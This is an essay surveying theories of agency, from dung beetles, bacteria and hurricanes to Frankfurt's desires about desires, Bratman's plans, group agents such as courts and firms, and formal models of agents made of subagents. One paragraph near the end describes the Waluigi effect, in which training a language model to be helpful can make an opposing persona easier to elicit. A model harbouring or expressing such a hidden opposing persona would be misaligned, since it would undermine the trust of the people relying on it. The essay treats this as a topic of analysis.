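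Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, sets two requirements for a scientific account of agency: it must locate agency among the causes of things and show that explanations in terms of agency are indispensable. Closure largely meets the first. For the second, Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, offer a more modest defence, that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter, need less computation and suggest hypotheses about how something works. This makes them useful much as Dennett's intentional stance is, but it falls short of what the self-maintenance view was meant to show.

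DiFrisco and Gawne also reject the idea that the organism as a whole directs its parts, because no experiment can disturb the whole without disturbing at least one part. They accept, however, that a property of a whole cell can affect its components. For example, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane opens and closes channels in the membrane, and the channels in turn change the voltage. Experimenters can change the voltage and measure how the channels respond, so at least some claims about higher-level control are testable.

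## Agency as control of lower levels by higher ones

*Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) argues that agency is the control of smaller parts of a system by the larger structures that contain them, and that bacteria, beetles, people and even storms have it. In two older theories, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt locates the higher level in people's desires about their own desires, and the philosopher Michael Bratman locates it in their plans.

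### Fields that guide what is inside them

Babcock and McShea's "field theory" begins with goal-directed behaviour, which has two features. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that path from many starting points. A dung beetle leaving a dung pile with its ball shows both. It needs to get away from other beetles that might steal the ball, and it holds its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand.

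The beetle needs its eyes, brain and legs for this, but they contain no information about which way leads away from the pile. The beetle gets that from the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When experimenters blocked beetles' view overhead with small shields, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea call the light a field, meaning a larger structure that surrounds a thing and directs it. The sky stays available wherever the beetle strays, whereas they argue that a beetle relying on a built-in map or a fixed series of steps would fail as soon as the map was wrong or something knocked it off course.

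They see the same arrangement in embryos, where chemical gradients that span many cells steer each cell toward its proper place and type. A cell's genes help make these chemicals but hold no information about where in the embryo the cell is. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, by the same authors, argues more generally that explaining goal-directed systems requires fields as well as mechanisms.

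The shield experiment shows that beetles need information from outside. It is weaker evidence that the source must be larger than the beetle, because a small lamp would also fill the space around the beetle with light. Babcock and McShea also count the noise of children on a beach as a field, so almost anything a creature can sense from many places seems to qualify.

### From goal-directed things to agents

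On this theory, a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it toward the bottom. It has almost no agency, because the field guiding it is outside it and the rock controls no part of itself. Every agent is goal-directed, but a goal-directed thing is an agent only to the extent that the fields guiding it are inside it.

Babcock and McShea illustrate this with two swimmers who move away from a beach. A rip current carries one out to sea. This swimmer can still paddle this way or that but cannot control the movement away from shore, so with respect to that movement they are like the rock. The other swims out to escape noisy children. The noise is also an outside field, but a want governs this swimmer's movement, and that want may correspond to a large pattern of activity in the brain. A motor control centre lies within that pattern, and nerves run from it to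 the muscles. The guiding field and the things it guides are both parts of the swimmer, so the swimmer is directing themselves. This description of the brain is a conjecture, and the theory's account of human action depends on something like it being true.

A bacterium has a simpler structure of the same kind. It has a layered wall around its cytoplasm, a genome within the cytoplasm, and a flagellum that the cell controls.

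Babcock and McShea argue that a beetle steered by light, or a swimmer steered by brain activity, can be in control of something even if prior causes determine what it does. They follow Dennett, who distinguished control from determination. In a deterministic world, the movements of someone's hand determine how a pair of dice will land, but the thrower has no control over the numbers. If the thrower could somehow choose the numbers, they would have control even if prior causes had determined the choice. Babcock and McShea's definition of control, which Dennett credited to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, is that A controls B if and only if changes in A are reliably reflected in changes in B.

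This definition does not explain why control should run downward. A nerve cell's membrane voltage and its channels affect each other, so by this definition each controls the other. The downward direction comes from a separate claim that larger things guide the smaller things inside them. That claim makes the result depend on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is the whole Earth, including its gravitational field, then the Earth directs one of its own parts when a rock falls down a well. Babcock and McShea accept that boundaries can be hard to locate, as with an ant and its colony, and think a theory of degrees can tolerate this. But a theory of degrees does not help much here, because moving the boundary changes the source of guidance from wholly outside the system to wholly inside it.

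### More levels, more agency

The theory treats agency as a matter of degree. A system with more nested levels of control generally has more agency, since each level is another place where one part can direct another. In the beetle, the optic lobe sends signals to a region called the central complex, which directs smaller structures within it, and these pass signals toward the motor system. The beetle also has separate systems for avoiding obstacles, finding mates, detecting dung and regulating its body. Each of these adds to its agency, so Babcock and McShea rank the beetle above the bacterium. They rank people above both, pointing out that a beetle cannot turn a doorknob, thread a needle or write an essay.

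They add that the link between levels and agency is only a heuristic. Control is never complete. A leg sometimes fails to do what its owner wants, and a driver has less control over a minivan than over a Porsche. Many nested levels make a high degree of agency possible, and even likely, but don't guarantee it.

This caveat rules out measuring agency by counting levels. Suppose each level passes on the direction it receives correctly nine times in ten. The original direction then survives two steps 81 per cent of the time, but six only about 53 per cent. Unless the levels also correct one another's errors, a deeper hierarchy gives the top less control over the bottom. The evidence for ranking people above beetles is also mostly about the range and precision of what people can do, which an observer could compare without counting levels.

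### A hurricane and an aimless bacterium

Two of the theory's results are surprising, and its authors accept both. One is that a hurricane has some agency. Warm, wet air rises from a tropical ocean, disturbances set it rotating, and the rising air stabilises and strengthens the rotation. Pressure differences then produce a calm eye with a wall around it. The warm air over the ocean directs the hurricane from outside, which gives the hurricane no more agency than the rock has. But the rotating mass of air directs the eye and its wall, which are inside the hurricane, so the hurricane partly directs itself.

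Babcock and McShea accept this because their definition requires internal control but not life. They also point to a rival definition by Sultan and colleagues, who restrict agency to living things but describe an agent as able "to transduce, configure, and respond to the conditions it encounters". A hurricane seems to do this when it takes in warm air and uses the energy to form and maintain itself.

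A defender of self-maintenance can answer with a fuller definition by Sultan and colleagues, which the John Templeton Foundation report quotes. It says that an agent contributes to its own persistence by regulating its structures and activities in response to conditions. A hurricane that drifts over land weakens and does nothing to get back to warm water. López-Díaz and Gershenson could exclude it for the same reason they exclude a whirlpool. This reply gives a good reason to deny that the hurricane has a goal of its own, though it won't persuade someone who thinks agency doesn't require one. Field theory also has a difficulty on its own terms, because it defines goal-directedness by persistence and plasticity, and Babcock and McShea do not show that the hurricane's eye and its wall have either.

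The other surprising result is Babcock and McShea's conclusion that a bacterium searching for food has more agency when there is no food gradient. The bacterium alternates between straight runs and random tumbles. In a gradient, its runs are longer where there is more food, so on average it moves toward the food. Without a gradient, it keeps running and tumbling but heads nowhere in particular. Babcock and McShea say it has more agency then because nothing outside it is directing where it goes, and they compare it to a person living beyond the reach of any law. On their account, a beetle with its eyes covered likewise gains agency as it becomes lost.

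They regard this as a virtue of the theory because they think agency, like many biological properties, is most useful in moderation. A bacterium that stays outside every gradient has full agency but starves. Organisms thrive by giving up some control to their surroundings in order to navigate.

A theory based on self-maintenance, such as Moreno and Mossio's, implies nearly the opposite, because swimming toward food keeps the cell alive. Its defender can say that the gradient informs the bacterium without overpowering it, and so no more reduces its agency than a road map reduces a driver's. The gradient affects the cell's course only through receptors and signals that the cell itself produces and maintains, whereas a rip current carries a swimmer out whatever the swimmer does. A dead bacterium would not swim up the gradient.

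The dice example makes the result harder to defend. Someone who throws dice determines how they land but doesn't control it. A bacterium that tumbles at random is similar, because its internal parts produce its direction without controlling where it ends up. Removing an outside influence doesn't give those parts control if the direction becomes random instead. Babcock and McShea could reply that the cell still controls its flagellum, but it also does that in a gradient. The claim about the bacterium is therefore weaker than the claim about the hurricane, which at least follows from the definition.

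### Desires about desires

Internal control raises a further problem in people. Someone addicted to a drug may take it while desperately wanting not to. Both the craving and the wish to resist it are inside the person, so guidance from within cannot explain why this person seems to have lost control. Explaining that also requires knowing which desire represents the person's own will.

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt distinguished between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving in order to understand it, without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt was more interested in "second-order volitions", in which someone wants a particular desire to be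 the one that moves them to act. An unwilling addict has such a volition, because they want to act on their desire to abstain rather than their desire for the drug.

Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a "wanton". Animals and young children are wantons, and some adults might be too. A wanton addict may have conflicting desires and reason carefully about how to get the drug, but has no view about which desire should prevail. Frankfurt held that having such a view is essential to being a person.

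*Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (1988) sets out Frankfurt's conditions for free will. A person must have second-order volitions, must not act on desires that conflict with them, and must act on the desires they do because of those volitions. In the paper's example, a teacher wants to leave a room to give a class, but a black cat is asleep over the door and the teacher is superstitious. After a struggle, the teacher gives in to the fear and decides to stay. No one is forcing the teacher to stay, but the teacher's will is not the one they want. The last condition excludes an addict who is delighted to be addicted. This addict's desires don't conflict, but the addict would act on the craving even if they did.

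### Where the hierarchy stops

Gary Watson objected that a person could be a wanton about their second-order desires. If a first-order desire is my own because I have a second-order desire in its favour, something must make the second-order desire my own too. Appealing to a third-order desire only raises the same question. A second-order desire is just another desire, so adding it to the conflict doesn't settle which desire has authority.

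Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a case in which a microchip or a hypnotist has implanted the higher-order desire. Such an implant could turn the unwilling addict into a willing one overnight. The addict's desires would then agree, but the addict would seem less free than before. Appealing to a desire one level higher does not solve the problem, because someone could have implanted that desire too.

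Frankfurt had anticipated the regress and argued that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with a desire. This commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary if it means only that the person refuses to continue the series. If the commitment itself ends the series, he argued, the levels are no longer fundamental, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

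Frankfurt later compared the decision to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures could check the answer forever, but can reasonably stop once they are confident that more checks would give the same result. Greenspan explains that Frankfurt also brought wholeheartedness into the theory to stop the appeal to ever higher desires. A wholehearted person is not divided about what they want to be moved by. This gives the series a principled end, but it doesn't solve the problem of the microchip, which could implant wholeheartedness too.

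Other replies put something different at the top of the hierarchy. Watson proposed values, the ends and principles a person would defend in a cool moment as part of a good life. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit their opponent with the racquet without seeing any value in doing so. On Watson's view, the player's own standpoint consists of what they value, whether or not they have any desires about their desires. The 1988 paper on Frankfurt's concept of free will keeps second-order desires but adds that a person forms a second-order volition only when their intellect represents the favoured desire as good, though the reasoning may be hasty or unconscious. This brings Frankfurt's view closer to Watson's, since a judgement about what is good now supports the higher desire.

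Bratman answers by appealing to the intentions or policies that people can form about their own deliberation, as the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article on his *Structures of Agency* explains. A recovering addict, for example, might adopt a policy of giving a craving no weight when deciding what to do. Such a policy more plausibly represents the person's own standpoint than a passing second-order desire does, because it helps to organise their thought and action over time. But manipulation could still produce one, so this answer is more convincing about the regress than about the microchip.

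None of these replies explains the agency of a creature that cannot reflect on its desires, and Frankfurt did not think they had to. In a later paper, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a spider walking across a table directly controls its legs, and that their movements have a purpose for the spider. It is active in a way that a spider being dragged is not. His hierarchy of desires therefore explains how persons differ from other agents, but leaves this difference between the two spiders unexplained.

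### Plans that contain subplans

Bratman's planning theory (1987) uses a hierarchy of ends and means. It treats intentions as elements of plans, which are usually partial when a person adopts them. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes someone who decides to pick up a book at a bookstore but leaves open which route to take and which credit card to use. Later she fills in the plan with subplans, such as an intention to pay with her MasterCard.

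The theory explains why limited agents need plans. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best action at every moment. Real agents take time to think, and the longer they think, the more likely the world is to change and make their conclusions obsolete. They also know too little about the future to settle every detail in advance. A partial plan lets them settle the main point now and the rest when they know more.

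For plans to do this job, they have to meet certain demands:

- **Consistency.** It should be possible to carry out all of one's plans together, given what one believes. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan that leaves the method of payment open.
- **Means-end coherence.** The agent must fill in the plan in time to carry it out. Someone who intends to read a certain book today has to work out how to get hold of it.
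- **Stability.** The agent should not keep reopening the plan, or it will save no effort.

Bratman and colleagues turned these demands into a design for a reasoning system. One component generates possible means to the ends the agent has already adopted, and another detects new opportunities. A filter then discards options incompatible with existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. The filter must require much less computation than deliberation, so it might, for example, check only whether two activities overlap in time.

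Since plans can turn out to be mistaken, a separate override mechanism lets some incompatible options through. Suppose the person on her way to the bookstore gets an invitation to lunch across town, and then a call saying that her child is ill. The filter should block the invitation, but the call should make her reconsider. If the mechanism is too sensitive, she will keep reconsidering her plans, and if it is not sensitive enough, she will go on to the bookstore despite the call. The higher level controls the lower one by limiting which options the agent considers, but it leaves the choice among them open.

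*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) questions the order of events in Bratman's theory. According to the paper, Bratman claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it switches the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The paper argues that reinforcement learning, in which agents choose, observe the outcome and learn when it differs from what they expected, challenges both claims. Someone who finds each step toward a goal harder than expected may well start to doubt the goal while still working out the steps. The override mechanism already allows for some reconsideration of this kind, so the objection weakens the case for a strict sequence more than the case for partial plans.

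In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman says that people are planning agents but that not all goal-directed agents are. A bacterium can move toward food without settling anything in advance or filling in the details later. His planning theory explains how a person's goal for next month can shape what they do today, but it takes for granted that the person can have goals and act on them.

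The three theories therefore need different kinds of hierarchy, and a system can have one without the others. In field theory the higher level physically surrounds the lower one, in Frankfurt's theory it is a desire about another desire, and in Bratman's it is an end that a subplan serves. A bacterium has parts within parts but, as far as anyone can tell, no desires about its desires and no plans. Frankfurt's wanton addict could plan how to get a month's supply of the drug without caring whether his craving should govern what he does. Someone else might want to be rid of a craving but have no plan for resisting it. Finding nested structures in a brain does not by itself show that its owner reflects or plans, and a detailed plan need not correspond to nested structures in the brain.

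## Agents composed of other agents

The levels of control in Babcock and McShea's theory need not be agents themselves. A beetle's optic lobe can direct smaller structures without having goals. But in some systems the parts do seem to be agents, such as the people in a company, who have their own plans, or the ants in a colony, which each look for food. Some researchers think agency recurs at many scales, from the cells in a body to the people in a company and perhaps the drives in a mind.

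The evidence about cells comes mostly from how bodies grow and heal. *Mind Everywhere* lists signs of goal-directedness, such as persistence and having several ways to reach the same goal, and applies them to cells as well as whole animals. For example, cells can build a newt's kidney tubule either by communicating with one another or by bending their internal skeletons. A salamander that loses part of a limb regrows just the right amount, so its tissues must somehow register how much is missing.

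Not everyone accepts that this makes cells agents. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, treats the cells of an animal as non-agents that together make up an agent. He counts bees as agents, and their hive as a further agent, but thinks each bee plays its part more or less mechanically. People are agents on any account of agency, and they know what they are doing when they work for a company. Companies, courts and states are therefore the clearest test of whether agents can make up another agent.

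### Groups with judgements of their own

People can act together without forming a new agent. In Pettit's example, strangers on a beach form a chain into the water to save a drowning child. Nothing about the group determines what it would have done if the child had instead been on a crumbling cliff. A company is different because it has lasting goals and procedures for pursuing them when circumstances change, even if its staff change.

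*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, by List, says that an agent must have states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. List argues that some groups really meet these conditions. Social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as maximising profit, for example, and political scientists modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. If a property is indispensable for explaining something's behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe it has that property. The argument does not apply to pedestrians on a street or workers on strike, because we can explain what they do person by person.

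A sceptic can reply that "the firm wants profit" is just shorthand for what its directors want. Christian List and Philip Pettit's best answer comes from voting. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* describes three judges who must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or someone forced the defendant to confess.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
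|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the first trial use inadmissible evidence? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Did someone force the confession? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Should there be a retrial? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority finds that neither ground for a retrial exists and that there should be a retrial anyway. The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two grounds and applying the law to the results. It then refuses the retrial, although two of its three judges favour one.

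Under this procedure, the judges' views on a retrial don't by themselves determine the court's verdict. Suppose B had found inadmissible evidence instead of a forced confession. The judges would still favour a retrial by two to one, but a majority would accept one of the grounds, so the court would grant the retrial. List and Pettit conclude that a rational group's judgement on a question must generally depend on its members' whole sets of judgements, not only on their answers to that question. Pettit reports that similar problems affect more or less any method that settles each issue using only the members' views on that issue.

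He suggests that a group take a provisional vote on each issue, check it against earlier votes, and reconsider if they conflict. The judges could then reverse any one of their three majority votes. The votes do not determine which one to reverse, so the judges have to decide together, and if nobody gives way, the court fails as an agent.

One objection is that members can vote strategically. If judge A wants a retrial but foresees that the court will refuse it, A can falsely vote that there was a forced confession. A majority then accepts that ground, and the court grants the retrial. In such a case, the members' own aims explain the outcome better than any judgement of the court's does. The voting example also shows only that talk of a group's judgement need not be shorthand for what most of its members think, not that the group is an agent. A spreadsheet could count the ballots on the two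 grounds, apply the law, and produce a verdict that most of the judges reject, but it would not be an agent. The case for calling the group an agent still depends on List's claim that we can't explain its behaviour otherwise.

### What a theory of hierarchical agency would need

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, thinks we lack the mathematics to describe agents composed of other agents. *Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024) discusses "superagents" composed of "subagents", in cases where Dennett's intentional stance is useful for both. Kulveit compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each understood part of it but had no common formalism.

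Kulveit's first requirement is that the mathematics describe every level with the same type of object. A model in which agents at the bottom vote and produce a "contract" does not meet it, because a contract is not an agent and cannot be a member of something larger. The theory should also allow different levels to have different beliefs, and to have goals about one another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Ideally, it would also define what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. Kulveit has in mind people who suppress some of their own desires and people whose desires "trust the whole", as well as AI systems with partly conflicting objectives.

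Richard Ngo, who began developing a "scale-free" theory of agency in 2025, has a similar aim but dislikes the word "hierarchical", because a hierarchical theory doesn't have to describe the same thing at every scale. It could have three layers that do three different things. Ngo prefers to speak of coalitions, because they usually divide into smaller coalitions. For example, an alliance consists of countries, and a country consists of provinces.

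A theory of this kind also has to explain why some collections of agents are not agents. One reader of Kulveit's post suggested a toy example based on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Each player tosses their coin instead of choosing a side, because the opponent might guess a choice. But no goal would give the pair a reason to toss both coins rather than choose sides, because some fixed choice would always do at least as well.

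Active inference, the approach associated with Friston, is the nearest thing to the formalism Kulveit wants, because it describes both what an agent expects and what it wants as beliefs. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), he gives the example of someone who predicts holding a cup and makes the prediction true by picking one up. By default, a system that acts on its predictions would just make its surroundings more predictable, so the theory adds "fixed priors", predictions that never change. For example, a body that always predicts a normal temperature has to keep warming or cooling itself to make the prediction true.

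Daniel Filan, who interviewed Kulveit, objected that beliefs are supposed to change to fit the world, whereas desires are supposed to change the world. If an agent only needs to see the cup it predicted, it could look at a picture of one instead. Kulveit replied that one can use the same mathematics to infer the most likely muscle movements from a predicted future, with lower levels of the system filling in the details. He accepts that the theory is unfinished and compares it to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists did not yet know which of their formulations were equivalent.

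### A committee whose members can veto

Economists usually model an agent as something that maximises a utility function. The standard defence is that anything else will waste resources or let others exploit it. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an exception, a committee that changes course only when every member agrees.

The sequel, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), gives an example with numbers. John and David share a pizza and sometimes get offers to swap it for another. They accept only if both prefer the new one. The table shows each person's utility for each topping.

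| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David will swap mushroom for pepperoni, which both like better. But John vetoes swapping either of these for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for either of them. The pair therefore has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two, so its preferences are incomplete.

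No single utility function describes the pair's preferences. If having no preference between two options means they have equal utility, then anchovy has the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, but the pair prefers pepperoni. Ranking anchovy above mushroom doesn't work either, because it implies that the pair would swap mushroom for anchovy, which John vetoes.

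Even so, nobody can exploit the pair by leading it in circles and charging a fee for each swap. Every swap it accepts makes both members better off, so the sum of their utilities always rises and the pair can never return to a pizza it has given up. Going from cheese to mushroom to pepperoni to sausage, for example, raises the sum from 0 to 3, then 5, then 8.

Wentworth also argued the converse, that any system whose preferences never form a cycle can be modelled as such a committee. The committee needs one member for each separate ranking required to reproduce the preferences, so the pizza example needs two. A finite number of members is always enough for a finite number of options, though infinitely many options may need infinitely many members.

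The result also covers preferences that depend on history. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth handles this by treating "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different states. A financial market can be hard to exploit and still have no utility function of its own. Its behavior also depends on history, because past trades determine each trader's wealth and therefore how the market responds to the next offer.

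This theorem shows that a committee could produce the behaviour, but not that one did. A single agent may also decline to choose between two options because it lacks information or time to think. Wentworth left open whether the result still holds when the outcomes of choices are uncertain.

### Why the committee may not last

Wentworth later accepted an objection to the original argument. The committee never accepts a bad swap, but it misses good ones, and its members could do better by making a deal in advance.

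Suppose, using invented numbers, that John and David have a 0.4 probability of starting with mushroom and being offered anchovy once, and a 0.6 probability of starting with anchovy and being offered pepperoni once. If both keep their vetoes, they refuse whichever offer they get, so David's expected utility is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 and John's is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4.

Suppose John promises not to veto the first swap, and David promises to give up his veto on the second with probability two-thirds. The chance of gaining an anchovy pizza is 0.4, and the chance of giving one up is 0.6 × 2/3, which is also 0.4. So they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. David's expected utility rises to 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, and John's rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8.

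*Why Not Subagents?* argues that such deals are available whenever preferences are incomplete in this way, and that members will keep making them until the group behaves like a single utility maximiser. If so, the group satisfies Kulveit's first requirement only after the deals, when it is a utility maximiser composed of utility maximisers. Before then it is a committee with vetoes, which is a different type of thing from its members.

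The argument has limits, and *Why Not Subagents?* presents it as a sketch. John and David may not find probabilities that suit them both unless they agree about which offers are likely. Oddly, the example has them think ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade. In real groups, negotiating also takes time, and members may break their promises.

Critics of the argument add that an agent with incomplete preferences need not act like this committee. It could compare whole plans at the start and reject any plan it considers worse than another. It would then avoid the loss without deciding whether it prefers anchovy to mushroom. The case for a single utility function is therefore strongest for groups that judge each offer separately and can make binding deals.

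### Combining agents as probabilities

The most substantial recent attempt to use one type of object at every level comes from Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent by a probability distribution over outcomes, in which the outcomes it favours have higher probabilities. To combine agents *P*₁ to *P*_n with weights β₁ to β_n that add up to 1, they multiply the probabilities together:

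*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) × *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × *P*_n(*o*)^β_n

Here *o* is an outcome and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is another distribution, so the group can itself be a member of a larger group. A member's welfare is the average of log *P*_i(*o*), and the member gains from joining if this average is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing a holiday. These figures are invented, and the two have equal weight.

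| | Coast | Mountains | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Ben | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Combined | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Ana's welfare is −0.54 nats alone and −0.51 nats together with Ben, who by symmetry gains as much as she does. Each strongly dislikes the other's second choice, so combining their preferences concentrates the probability on the coast, which both like best.

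If they averaged their probabilities instead, the coast would stay at 0.80 and the other two would get 0.10 each. Ana's welfare would fall to −0.81, because she would end up in the city too often. Averaging amounts to picking a member at random and letting that member decide. Lee and colleagues prove that it can never make one member better off without making another worse off.

They also prove that such a gain is impossible with only two outcomes, whatever the weights. Suppose Ana gives the coast 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.6, with the mountains as the only alternative. The combined probability of the coast is about 0.71. Ben gains because he gets his favourite more often than before, but Ana loses. If they had different favourites, both would lose. A third outcome makes mutual gains possible for some groups, but for others no choice of weights lets every agent gain.

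A theorem relevant to Kulveit's question about kindness shows that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. Similarly, a trade union might benefit from a deal that harms some of its members. So even if a superagent is good for the agents immediately below it, it may be bad for those agents' own subagents.

Another theorem shows that any of these distributions can be split into any number of different subagents. This is useful for building a theory with many levels, but it also means that a successful split is not evidence that the subagents exist. Lee and colleagues accept that their subagents need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a neural network.

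They apply the mathematics to a pattern in language models called the Waluigi effect, in which training a model to be helpful can make the opposite behaviour easier to elicit. Suppose a helpful "persona" gains weight but the model's behaviour has to stay almost the same. If no other helpful persona loses weight, some opposing persona must gain weight to cancel the change. The proof assumes that behaviour barely changes, so it does not show that making a model much more helpful through training must also strengthen an opposing persona.

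The measure of welfare is the most questionable part of the theory. It treats what an agent expects as what it wants, but someone who is almost sure it will rain may be hoping for sun. Lee and colleagues defend this choice for neural networks by pointing out that training rewards them for assigning high probability to the right outputs. Filan's objection about beliefs and desires still applies if the theory is meant to cover people.

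Two other recent formalisms explain when a higher level exists or what it controls, but not how its goals relate to those of the agents below it. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) counts a higher-level object as an agent if it remains stable under the rules of its own level and its feasible actions affect what happens outside it. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) places the boundary of an agent between levels, not between body and environment. The lower level contains both the body and its surroundings, and the agent is the law by which the higher level controls them to reduce error.

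### How much a whole adds to its parts

Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, asks whether a group has more agency than its parts, rather than whether it is an agent. His answer depends on how well the group resolves conflicts that keep its parts from reaching their goals.

Watson starts with a ball that rolls downhill and gets stuck in a dip because it would have to go up before it could reach lower ground. He then imagines many balls on separate slopes, linked so that one ball's descent may push another up. The system can get stuck with some balls low and others high, even though a better arrangement exists. If reorganising the links lets the balls as a whole get lower, the system has gained agency relative to its parts. A settled state is better if it leaves less total conflict, so Watson can compare total conflict before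 and after the links are reorganised.

In a hypothetical example, three colleagues use an old computer program. Each gets one point for every colleague who uses the same program, plus one point for using a new program.

| Colleagues who have switched | Total points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 |

Nobody will switch first, because doing so would lower their own score from 2 to 1. If they are organised to get through this dip, each ends up with 3 points. On Watson's measure, the organised team has more agency than three people who each look only one step ahead, an improvement of 3 points. He compares this to delayed gratification, where an agent gives up something now to get more later.

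Parts can become organised without a manager. In simulations that Watson describes, a network repeatedly settles into a stable state until a random shock knocks it out. Connections gradually strengthen between parts that tend to be in matching states. The network can usually reach better solutions from more starting points, so it visits them more often and learns to favour them. It can even find good solutions it has never visited before. In another model, self-interested individuals who changed how much they attended to each relationship ended up with higher total utility, measured by their original interests.

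Watson also wants to show that the resulting organisation belongs to the whole. He uses a small neural network that must give a positive output when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It has two intermediate units, and either unit can do any of eight jobs as long as the other does a complementary one. Two such networks can get all four training examples right and still give different outputs for half of the other possible inputs. Explaining what one unit does therefore requires knowing what the other does, and the training examples do not determine which job either unit does.

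The measure requires someone to choose goals for the parts, though not for the whole, and Watson accepts that different choices give different answers. If the three colleagues liked the old program, the same reorganisation would make things worse. The choice is harder for the cells in a body. Watson suggests that they do well there because single-celled organisms don't normally form colonies of tens of trillions that survive for decades on land. But a skin cell's descendants die with the body, while an amoeba's can go on dividing. Whether the body serves its cells' interests depends on whether one counts numbers and lifespan or the survival of each lineage.

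A company can also be very good at making a profit while making all its employees miserable. It would count as an agent under List's argument, because its goal explains what it does, but it would have little or no agency beyond that of its staff under Watson's measure. It seems better to read the measure as showing how well a whole serves its parts, which is one way to organise a group but isn't necessary for the group to pursue a goal.

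### One mind or many

If companies can be agents composed of agents, perhaps people are too. Wentworth suggests that human behaviour resembles the choices of a committee whose members have competing wants. He imagines a future AI that could scan all the connections in a human brain, and he would bet that it would find several optimisers that negotiate rather than just one.

Another reader of Kulveit's post thought the metaphor of subagents might turn out to be useful, but considered this approach an inefficient direction for research. The reader pointed out that psychologists and economists use mathematics for parts of a complex system but usually combine several tools to understand the whole, so a single formal theory may be the wrong goal.

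Kulveit replied that he expects the first artificial general intelligence to be composite in roughly the way a human mind is. The parts of a composite agent don't have to be separate programs, and the whole doesn't have to be powerful. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society is a superagent with little agency, although its members have a great deal. He also thinks the problem differs from the usual questions in psychology. A psychologist may only need to predict what a conflicted person will do, whereas Kulveit wants to be able to say what would count as a fair resolution.

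This is a good reason to want the theory, but it doesn't show that a mind's parts are agents. The formal results don't show it either, because Wentworth's committees and Lee and colleagues' distributions can represent a system with no agents among its parts. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has a craving and a wish to resist it, and one could describe these as two agents or as two desires. Calling the craving an agent would be more justified if it adapted to resistance, for instance if blocking one route to the drug led the person to find excuses for taking another. Even then, the craving and the wish to resist might share the same memory and planning abilities, whereas each member of a committee has their own.

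## Whether every agent must be hierarchical

The claim that every agent is hierarchical can mean at least four things. It can mean that higher levels in an agent control lower ones, as Babcock and McShea hold, or that an agent consists of smaller agents, like Kulveit's superagents. It can also mean that an agent breaks its goals into subgoals, as people do in Bratman's theory of planning, or that it has attitudes about its own attitudes, such as Frankfurt's desires about desires.

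Frankfurt himself did not think agency requires desires about desires, since he counted even a walking spider as active. The other three versions need more discussion.

### Levels with and without a boss

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) calls a system hierarchic if it consists of subsystems that themselves consist of subsystems, down to some lowest level. A company with divisions and departments fits this definition, and so does a diamond, which consists of carbon atoms that consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Every physical agent is hierarchical in this sense, but so are objects that are not agents, such as stones. Simon uses "formal hierarchy" for the narrower case in which each subsystem answers to a boss. He adds that even in human organisations this hierarchy "exists only on paper", because people also deal with one another in many other ways.

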